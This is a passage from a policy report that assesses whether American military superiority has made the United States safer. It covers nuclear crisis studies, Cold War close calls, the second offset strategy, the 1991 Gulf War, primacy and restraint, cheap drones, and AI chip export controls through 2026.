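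The two studies measure different things. Kroenig includes successful deterrence, so he counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996 as an American victory because China did not attack Taiwan. Sechser and Fuhrmann would not count it as coercion. Kroenig's sample contains only confrontations between nuclear states, while most of the confrontations in Sechser and Fuhrmann's sample involve at least one side without nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority could help a country keep what it has without helping it take more.

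Sechser and Fuhrmann also re-examined Kroenig's 20 crises, using the outcomes recorded in the dataset he had started from. The superior side won ten, the inferior side won two (the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and the war in Angola in 1975), and eight had no winner. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared the superior side's ten wins in 20 crises to a coin flip, which is misleading because it counts the crises without a winner as losses. The superior side won ten of the twelve crises that had a winner, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 4 times in 100.

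That gives Kroenig some support, but it is fragile. Reclassifying two of the ten victories as draws would raise the figure to about 11 in 100. The cases are also not independent. The United States was on the winning side in seven of the ten, and it was richer than its opponents and had a stronger navy, so warheads may not have been the cause. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that he had been overconfident and that small changes to his classifications altered the result a good deal.

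Kroenig also criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, in which weak states appear to coerce more successfully than strong ones. He took this as a sign that something was wrong with the coding. A possible answer is that strong states succeed less often because they demand more. But the same could be true of nuclear states, in which case their low success rate does not show that nuclear weapons are useless for coercion.

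Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both sides of the debate have neglected this selection problem. A government that expects to lose usually concedes before a crisis develops. The crises that do occur tend to be between states with a similar mix of capability and determination, so the initial balance of forces cannot predict who will win. If superiority always made the weaker side concede early, there might be no crises to study. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises follow different logics, which is why results depend on the cases chosen.

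Warhead counts may be the wrong measure of the nuclear balance. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, used archives and interviews to show that American and Soviet leaders understood the balance in inconsistent and subjective ways. He also reran both tests with better measures. According to Air University's *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, he found little sign that the nuclear balance affected either crises or threats. The tests make it hard to believe that superiority is decisive, but with only 20 crises they could easily miss a modest effect.

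### Whether parity made the United States less safe

The same list of crises allows a rough comparison of American results before and after parity. Between 1950 and 1967, when the United States was far ahead, it was involved in seven crises, of which it won four, lost one and drew two. Between 1970 and 1984 it was involved in another seven, and won two, lost two and drew three. The record got somewhat worse, as people who value superiority would expect, but with so few cases a single different outcome would change the comparison.

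The two losses after 1970, in Angola and Afghanistan, worried American officials, who thought parity had made Soviet leaders bolder in poor countries. But the United States had also just withdrawn from Vietnam, and the Senate voted in December 1975 to cut off covert aid in Angola, so Moscow had other reasons to expect little resistance. Neither loss involved an attack on the United States or a threat to its vital interests. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe or try again to force the Western allies out of Berlin. In 1971 it signed an agreement guaranteeing their access to the city, which it had blockaded during the American nuclear monopoly and threatened repeatedly between 1958 and 1961.

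*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* tested deterrence more directly and found that superiority did not make a state's opponents less likely to start a nuclear crisis against it. Khrushchev's decision in 1962 fits that result.

Parity did make the United States less safe in one respect. A Soviet attack may have been no more likely than before, but it would have been far worse. In 1962 the Soviet Union could have killed millions of Americans. Government studies in the late 1970s put American deaths from a full-scale attack at between 20 million and 165 million, depending on the targets, the amount of warning and the shelters available. Superiority might have limited the damage if deterrence had failed. But the United States could have kept its superiority only if the Soviet Union had stopped building up its nuclear forces, and no American programme after 1957 led it to stop.

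### Close calls

How much this extra damage matters depends on how close deterrence came to failing. The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence that deterrence was reliable than it seems, because even with a 2 per cent chance of war every year, there would have been a 45 per cent chance of getting through forty years without one.

On 27 October 1962 American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba. Their crews did not know that it had a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, the heat was severe, and by one crew member's account its captain thought war had begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped talk him out of it. Other witnesses remembered the episode as less dramatic. Preble and Ruiz argue that theories based on counting warheads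 cannot explain a crisis that depended on one person's judgement, outside the control of either head of state.

The United States then had roughly ten times as many deliverable warheads as the Soviet Union, so the danger of accidental war predated parity. Parity may have changed that danger, because MIRVs gave each government more reason to launch its silo missiles on warning, before enemy warheads arrived. On 9 November 1979 a training program loaded by mistake made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms.

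Soviet warning systems failed as well. In September 1983 a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably caused the false alarm. Petrov later said he reached his conclusion partly because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles.

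## Precision weapons and the years without a rival, 1975 to 2021

NATO's armies in Europe were smaller than those of the Soviet Union and its allies. Once the Soviets reached nuclear parity and could retaliate against American cities, threatening nuclear war was a doubtful way to make up the difference, so the Pentagon turned to precision weapons. It first used them on a large scale in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed. For about two decades after that, the United States was closer to military supremacy than any other country had been in modern history.

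### The second offset strategy

An offset strategy is a plan to make up for an enemy's larger numbers with better technology. The first, in the 1950s, relied on the American lead in nuclear weapons. William Perry, who ran weapons development at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981, helped design the second. In *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997), he recalled that the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as the West. He saw no way to enlarge NATO's forces enough to match them, so he called the strategy a necessity and "no great leap of brilliance".

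Perry worked for the defence secretary, Harold Brown, a physicist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017) credits Brown with bringing stealth aircraft, precision bombs and cruise missiles into production. It adds that the Carter administration began the military build-up that people usually associate with Ronald Reagan.

A Soviet attack would have come in waves, with fresh divisions moving up from far behind the front. NATO might have stopped the first wave and still lost to the next. Perry wanted to combine three kinds of equipment to destroy the later divisions on their way to the front. Radar and other sensors would find the tanks, and guided weapons would hit them. Stealth aircraft, which reflect very little radar energy back to the enemy, would carry weapons through Soviet air defences.

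Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* (2016) describes how an experimental programme called Assault Breaker joined some of these pieces. An aircraft's radar would detect a column of moving tanks and send its position to a ground station, which would fire a missile. The aircraft would keep tracking the column during the missile's flight. Above the column, the missile would release small munitions that guided themselves to the tanks. The Pentagon never fielded Assault Breaker as a complete system, but it developed a long-range army missile and a radar aircraft from the work.

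Some of the technology had already worked in Vietnam. American aircraft had failed to destroy the Thanh Hoa Bridge in 871 attacks, then destroyed it in 1972 with laser-guided bombs. The crew points a weak laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. This works only when the air is clear enough, which was a serious weakness in cloudy Europe.

Critics of the second offset thought its weapons would fail in the confusion of battle and ordinary soldiers could not maintain them. NATO never had to find out in Europe whether the critics were right, and Perry said in 1997 that he was thankful for that.

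### Marshal Ogarkov's alarm

The Soviet military took the new weapons seriously. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, said in 1984 that new technology was making conventional weapons "almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction". *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) traced the same view through the writings of many other Soviet officers. Ogarkov thought a nuclear first strike would be suicidal, because the other side would always have enough weapons left to retaliate. Precision weapons could do much of the same military work as nuclear weapons without radioactive fallout, so a government might actually use them.

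Soviet officers also wrote that NATO meant to use these weapons in a surprise attack on Eastern Europe. Perry had intended them to stop a Soviet blitzkrieg, but in Moscow they looked like preparations for a Western one, as the security dilemma would predict. But FitzGerald warns that Soviet writers often used "American doctrine" as a cover for discussing their own plans, so these articles are uncertain evidence of what Soviet officers feared.

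Robert Work, a later deputy defence secretary, told a more dramatic story. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports him saying that the Soviet General Staff ran its models in 1984 and concluded "Game over". Work told this story about thirty years later, while arguing for a new offset strategy. The Soviet officers FitzGerald describes seem less resigned, since they were developing new methods of combat and wanted similar weapons of their own. She also found no evidence for the popular belief that Ogarkov lost his post for demanding new technology.

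### Whether technological lag ended the Cold War

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that material decline, including a technological lag, was a major reason Soviet leaders gave up the rivalry. Soviet growth rates fell by half between 1975 and 1980. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked at 57 per cent of the size of the American one in 1970, a figure many critics consider too high. The armed forces took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share, and subsidies to Eastern Europe were rising.

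The gap was greatest in electronics. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers and American factories made 8,668,000. Many Soviet officials still had confidence in their existing weapons, but they worried about the next generation, which would depend on chips that Soviet industry could not make. American policy had contributed to the gap. *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese 2023) describes how a US-led coalition embargoed computer technology, while the Soviet Union bought and stole it instead of creating its own.

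Robert English gives more credit to people and ideas, arguing in his book that Soviet foreign policy changed because of an intellectual revolution among liberal scholars and officials, whom Mikhail Gorbachev brought into power. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that the new thinking was itself largely a product of decline. They and English also disagree about whether Soviet hardliners had a workable alternative to retrenchment, a question Brooks and Wohlforth took up again in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*.

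Soviet decline explains why Soviet leaders wanted cheaper commitments, but not fully why they let Eastern Europe go without a fight. North Korea fell much further behind the United States in the following decade and neither opened up nor disarmed. English is probably right that another general secretary could have kept the contest going for years, though his own people would have suffered greatly.

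Even if Brooks and Wohlforth are entirely right, they have shown the value of productive capacity and a technological lead, not of military dominance, which the United States did not have over the Soviet Union in 1985. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *American Grand Strategy* (2015) also treats economic vitality as the main lesson, since Western prosperity attracted other countries and paid for a competition that bankrupted Moscow. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the Gulf War of 1991 played "no small role" in the Soviet collapse that year by exposing Soviet weapons as obsolete, but the war came too late to explain the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev had already let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989 and accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990.

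### Loss rates in the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The following January, a coalition led by the United States began a bombing campaign that lasted almost six weeks, and then drove the Iraqi army out in four days of ground fighting. The coalition used weapons from the second offset against an army with mostly Soviet equipment.

The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, or fewer than one in 3,000. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) calculates that this was less than a tenth of the Israeli loss rate in the 1967 war and less than a twentieth of the German rate in Poland and France in 1939 and 1940. The most accurate forecast of coalition losses published before the war was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

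On 26 February an American cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm, near a line on the map called 73 Easting. One troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire had destroyed one American vehicle and killed one American.

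### Technology, skill and air power

Many people concluded that technology, especially in the air, had won the war. Lewis, in *The Persian Gulf War*, writes that "air power won the Gulf War". In this view, stealth aircraft and guided bombs destroyed the Iraqi army's equipment and morale, so the ground troops had little left to fight.

Biddle accepts that the Iraqi conscripts near the border had no will to fight, but he shows that this explanation fails for the better units. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, which destroyed less than 24 per cent of the Republican Guard's tanks. At least 600 of the surviving tanks belonged to units that fought back, whereas the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. Better tanks do not explain the result either, since US Marines in tanks of 1960s design lost fewer tanks than the army did. In training exercises in the Californian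 desert, American units in modern M1A1 tanks nearly always lost to a skilled opposing force equipped as if it had Soviet T-72s.

Biddle's explanation combines technology and skill. The Iraqis piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles marked each tank's position from thousands of metres away, and American shells went through them. Iraqi outposts also gave the main force no warning. Weeks of bombing had taught tank crews to stay out of their vehicles, so many were in shelters when the Americans arrived. American technology made such mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars, and well-trained American crews took advantage of them, hitting with 85 per cent of their shots at 73 Easting.

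To test this, he used computer simulations that the US Army and a research institute had built from a minute-by-minute record of the battle. The simulations changed one or two conditions at a time. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let American gunners see through the sandstorm.

| American technology and skill | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
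| As in the battle | No warning | 5 |
| As in the battle | Poor positions | about 2 |
| As in the battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Full technology, but a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | more than 25 |

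When the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles despite their technology. If the Iraqis made either mistake, American losses stayed very low. Taking away the Americans' thermal sights and control of the air also raised their losses to about twenty times the original figure. Technology therefore mattered a great deal, but mainly against an enemy that made mistakes.

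These results come from a model of one battle. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) explains that the model gave Iraqi crews American levels of skill in everything except the two mistakes. The figure of almost 50 therefore applies to a battle against a much better Iraqi army than the real one.

Daryl Press argues that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough on its own. He points to the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at very close range and failed to pierce the front armour of the M1. Biddle answers that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which is easier than attacking, and that the Iraqis at Wadi al-Batin shot very badly but still destroyed four M1s by hitting the sides or rear. His main objection is that Press explains why the coalition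 won easily, when what needs explaining is why it lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000.

The two men agree that bombing did not decide the war. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, concludes that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary". He emphasises the training and equipment of American and British ground troops, and the bad timing of Iraq's invasion.

Winning matters more to American security than the exact loss rate, so Press's question is at least as important as Biddle's. But Biddle's answer matters more for a war with a capable opponent. If he is right, better weapons can't guarantee a victory with few losses against a skilled army, and cutting training to pay for them is a mistake.

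The Gulf War also changed what American leaders wanted from technology. Perry said that the new weapons had provided more than an offset against an enemy of equal numbers, and that the Pentagon now aimed for "force dominance". The Mitchell Institute (2001) wrote that people now expected wars to be "short, decisive, and accomplished with a minimum of casualties", but the American war in Afghanistan, which began that October, lasted almost twenty years.

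### Command of the commons

The political scientist Barry Posen described American dominance in "Command of the Commons", an article published in the summer of 2003, soon after American troops had taken Baghdad. The commons are the sea, space, and the air above about 15,000 feet, which no state owns and which give access to much of the world. A state commands them if it gets far more military use out of them than any other state, can deny them to others, and is sure to win any fight over them. The United States could move an army across an ocean and supply it there, and no other state could stop it.

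Posen thought this command did not extend to what he called "contested zones", which were coastal waters, the air at low altitudes, and land, especially in cities and mountains. Local fighters there know the ground and usually care more about the outcome than the Americans do. They also have plenty of young men and cheap weapons that work well at short range. In the war over Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian fire, and Serbian forces hid much of their equipment. Serbia gave up the province after 78 days of bombing. But a Serbian crew using a Soviet missile system from the early 1960s had shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft, partly because the crew moved often and kept its radar on for only seconds at a time.

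### The September 11 attacks

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed 2,977 people, more than had died at Pearl Harbor. One of the planes hit the Pentagon, the headquarters of the most powerful armed forces in the world. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plot had cost between $400,000 and $500,000. It found that the air force had fourteen fighters on alert to defend the continental United States that morning. Their crews had trained mainly to intercept aircraft coming from abroad.

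September 11 was a large-scale attack by this report's definition, and it came when no state could rival American power. Supremacy was therefore not sufficient for security. Defenders of supremacy can fairly reply that it deters states, and that no state carried out the attack. The hijackers intended to die, and al-Qaeda had no cities that the United States could threaten in return. The Taliban government of Afghanistan did have something to lose, but American power did not persuade it to expel al-Qaeda before the attack or to hand over Osama bin Laden afterwards.

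Bin Laden had named the American troops in Saudi Arabia among his main grievances. They had been there since the crisis over Kuwait, so the use of American power in 1991 helped create the motive for the 2001 attack. But he also objected to sanctions on Iraq and American support for Israel, and al-Qaeda kept fighting after nearly all the troops left Saudi Arabia in 2003. A smaller American presence might have made the attack less likely, but it is hard to say by how much.

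### Iraq and Afghanistan

American forces and their Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban in about two months. Military dominance helped make Americans safer by letting the United States destroy al-Qaeda's training camps and hunt its leaders for the next two decades. No foreign group has since attacked the United States on the scale of September 11, though better intelligence and locked cockpit doors are part of the reason. But dominance could not create an Afghan government that would survive without American help. The Taliban retook Kabul on 15 August 2021, before the last American troops had left.

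The United States took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, and about 140 Americans had died by the beginning of May. The Bush administration had justified the war as a way to remove chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Precision weapons were of limited use against insurgents who looked like civilians. More than 4,000 Americans died in the years that followed, many of them killed by roadside bombs that insurgents made from old artillery shells.

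In September 2021 the Costs of War project at Brown University estimated that the wars after September 11 had a total cost of $8 trillion, including $2.2 trillion for the future care of veterans. It also estimated that violence in these wars had killed between 897,000 and 929,000 people, including about 7,000 American service members. Around 176,000 had died in Afghanistan and between 275,000 and 306,000 in Iraq. The death toll includes wars in which American forces played a smaller part, such as Yemen's, so it does not measure how many people the United States killed.

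### Primacy and restraint

Primacy is the strategy of keeping the United States stronger than any other state or likely coalition. Its premise, according to a Hudson Institute essay, is that the world is closest to peace when one state outmatches the rest or when the strongest states balance each other. Wohlforth set out the theory in a 1999 article on the stability of a world with one superpower. He argued that when one state is far ahead, no other can hope to win a contest for leadership, and the rest have less reason to fear and fight one another.

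In 2013, Brooks, Wohlforth and John Ikenberry applied this to policy in "Don't Come Home, America", which defends a strategy they call deep engagement. They argue that American alliances restrain old rivalries in Europe and East Asia and discourage countries such as Japan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons. They also think the United States gets more cooperation on trade because other countries depend on it for protection. They consider the cost moderate because the country has supported much larger military budgets before without obvious harm to its economy.

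In his 2014 book *Restraint*, Posen argues for a strategy of that name. He thinks the United States is already very safe because it has two oceans, weak neighbours, a huge economy and a secure second strike. In his account, American protection lets rich allies spend too little on their own defence and some allies take risks they would otherwise avoid. It also leads other states to resist and draws the country into wars among people whose nationalism it does not understand. He wants to withdraw most American forces from Europe and the Middle East and cut the army sharply. But he would keep a navy strong enough to command the sea, so even this leading advocate of restraint does not propose giving up every form of supremacy.

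The claim that dominance prevented great-power war is hard to confirm. No great powers fought each other between 1991 and 2021, but none had between 1953 and 1991 either, when the United States had a serious rival and, from about 1970, no nuclear superiority. Nuclear deterrence explains both periods. Primacy might still have prevented smaller wars or the spread of nuclear weapons, and the best evidence that it did is the Asian and European allies that chose not to build them. In an ISSF roundtable on Brooks and Wohlforth's later book, Rosemary Kelanic objected that the United States had a peer competitor until 1990. The Cold War record is therefore little evidence of how the strategy works without one.

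Advocates of restraint say that American dominance provoked resistance. Scholars in the 1990s expected other states to form a coalition against the United States, but Tod Lindberg points out that most of them supported its power or pretended to. His argument is a good one for the first fifteen years or so. But North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, three years after the invasion of Iraq, and Russia cited the growth of NATO when it attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. China spent two decades building missiles to keep American ships and aircraft away from its coast. Each government had other motives too. Russia might have wanted to control Ukraine whatever NATO did, and North Korea's nuclear programme began long before the Iraq war.

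The claim about needless wars is stronger. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro calculated in 2011 that the first two decades after the Cold War made up less than 10 per cent of American history but more than 25 per cent of the country's time at war. Brooks and Wohlforth can reply that a wiser president could have protected America's allies without invading Iraq. John Mearsheimer's *The Great Delusion* (2018; reviewed by Jervis, Layne and colleagues, 2019) blames such wars on a liberal ideology that ignored nationalism and the limits of American power. Still, supremacy removed the main external obstacle to invading Iraq, although it did not make the invasion inevitable. No other country could have sent an army to Baghdad from another continent, and a United States with a rival to worry about might have hesitated.

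People who favour primacy have their own reason to regret these wars. A Washington Examiner book review, *Brendan Simms's new book asks, have great powers returned?*, lists the war on terror among the errors that used up resources while Russia and China recovered.

### Why advanced weapons are hard to copy

Planners expected the American lead in precision weapons to be short. According to War on the Rocks, a task force at the end of the Cold War thought precision strike and stealth would soon be available to potential adversaries. Thirty years later, only a few countries had stealth aircraft of their own design.

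The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli explained this in "Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (2019), arguing that weapons have become so complex that knowing what a rival has built is no longer enough to build it. An F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and an F-22 has 1.7 million. Thousands of parts affect one another in ways that engineers discover only by testing, and much of what they learn stays in their heads and working habits, so spies can't copy it. A country needs its own experienced firms and laboratories before stolen plans are much use.

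"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares Germany's imitation of the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's imitation of the American F-22 fighter. Britain commissioned the *Dreadnought* in December 1906, and Germany had its first equivalent in service within three years because its shipyards already had most of the necessary skills. China had far better access to American secrets than Germany had to British ones, through computer espionage and an open world economy, but still took much longer to match the F-22. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017 with Russian-designed engines because Chinese ones were not good enough.

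The lead was real, but it lasted about twelve years, and somewhat longer for engines. China has since fitted Chinese engines to the J-20 and had about 300 J-20s by 2025. The United States stopped at 187 production F-22s, although it also has hundreds of the newer F-35. Gilli and Gilli's theory explains why a rival catches up slowly, but it does not imply that a rival never will, particularly one with China's industrial capacity.

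### Cheap drones

A rival may not need to copy an advanced weapon if something much simpler can defeat it. Small attack drones cost a few hundred dollars and use cameras, motors and radio parts from the consumer market, so Gilli and Gilli's barrier to imitation hardly applies to them. In 2023 the United States gave Ukraine 31 M1 tanks, improved versions of those that had won at 73 Easting. By April 2024 Ukraine had pulled them back from the front, partly because Russian drones could easily find and hit them.

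The same thing has happened to other expensive weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. In spring 2025 the Houthi movement in Yemen shot down at least seven American Reaper drones, which cost about $30 million each. American ships were also using missiles worth $2 million or more against Houthi drones that cost a tiny fraction as much.

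The United States now also copies its adversaries' weapons. In December 2025 the American command in the Middle East announced a squadron of attack drones modelled on Iran's Shahed, which cost about $35,000 each. It first used these drones in combat when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait.

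Advanced weapons remain useful. In April 2024 Iran sent about 170 drones at Israel, and Israel, the United States and their partners stopped nearly all of them. In June 2025 seven American B-2 stealth bombers, a product of the second offset, flew to Iran, bombed its nuclear sites and left without being fired on. Antonio Calcara and colleagues, including Gilli and Gilli, argued in 2022 that drones had joined an old contest between hiding and finding in which the advantage keeps shifting. The wars since then fit that view reasonably well, although the smallest drones have needed less skill and support than Calcara and his colleagues expected.

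Posen's contested zones have therefore become larger and more dangerous for American forces, while the United States still has the best means of striking from a distance. Cheap drones could also endanger American forces at home. For 17 days in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, where the air force keeps F-22s, and officials could not work out who had sent them.

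## Export controls on AI chips and the policy of keeping the largest lead

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough. In advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Three weeks later the Commerce Department barred companies from selling the best AI chips to China without a licence, which it would normally refuse.

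The United States had tried something similar in the 1940s, when it bought up uranium ore partly to keep it from the Soviet Union. The scarce input for AI is compute, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run their models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

### Four years of changing rules

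| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and the machines that make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New limits that cover chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-speed memory and more chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper, never enforced |
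| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| August 2025 | H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the much faster H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, issued four sets of rules between October 2022 and December 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The first set covered only chips that were fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 chip and sold the result in China as the A800. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS presented the 2023 rules as closing such loopholes. Nvidia then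 designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the processing power of its best chip but enough fast memory to remain good at running AI models.

Donald Trump changed direction several times. He stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them that summer, and in December said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20. His administration also agreed to a trade truce with China, and in November 2025 BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put off a rule that would have extended existing restrictions to more Chinese companies. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required H200 exporters to show that their sales to China would not delay chips for American customers, and let them send China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped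 to customers in the United States. BIS said the looser policy was needed to maintain American technological superiority, which had also been the reason for the earlier restrictions.

Beijing then held up the chips that Washington had approved. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the US allowed each Chinese buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s at the reported price of about $27,000.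 Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips and has not explained why.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

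When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a Commerce regulation. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused Commerce of acting too slowly against a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, American officials have been trying to protect relations with China as well as the size of the lead.

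### How the controls work

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 rules required a licence for chips rated 4,800 or more, and for some less powerful ones that packed a lot of processing into a small area. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold. The remote-access rule applies when the chips in one data centre, or in a group of linked ones, have a total TPP above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Companies train frontier models, the most capable at any given time, on tens of thousands of chips or more.

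The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because TSMC uses American machines and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims the right to control goods that foreigners make with American technology. This lets Washington stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Chinese companies, as well as stop Nvidia from selling such chips to them.

The controls on chipmaking machinery aim to keep China from making its own AI chips. The most advanced chips have features so small that manufacturers print them with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that do this, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which need more steps to make the same pattern and produce more defective chips. The factories also struggle to make enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to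 an AI chip.

### Where they leak

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy, because export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the maker of the Claude models, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that an American agency began mapping these arrangements after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong new model, Kimi K3. BIS (2026) had already told exporters, in guidance from May 2026, that they still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

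Smugglers also bring chips into China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be around a million chips, at about 1.5 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and cooling.

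Nanos and his co-authors draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it shipped them to, so the difference consists of servers that passed through other countries. Many were ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia in 2026 cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what a server full of AI chips costs. They value this trade at about $11 billion or more for the year. That would pay for roughly 220,000 chips at eight to a server, so most of the larger estimate must rest on other years or on data that the firm sells to its subscribers.

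Chinese companies can also copy some of the abilities of American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers from American models, and OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. Chip controls don't prevent this, although a company still needs compute to train on the answers. Nanos and colleagues write that the November rule leaves another gap, because a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

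### What CoCom achieved

For most of the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to communist countries together with its allies in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which operated from 1950 to 1994 and eventually had 17 members. The members agreed on lists of forbidden goods, and any one could veto an exception. Each government enforced the lists itself, some much more strictly than others.

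CoCom probably helped keep Soviet computing behind. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Copying saved them design work but committed them to staying several years behind. It is hard to say how much of the lag CoCom caused, because Soviet managers had little reason to adopt new machines and central planning would have produced poor computers under free trade too. The embargo also did not prevent the Soviet Union from reaching nuclear parity.

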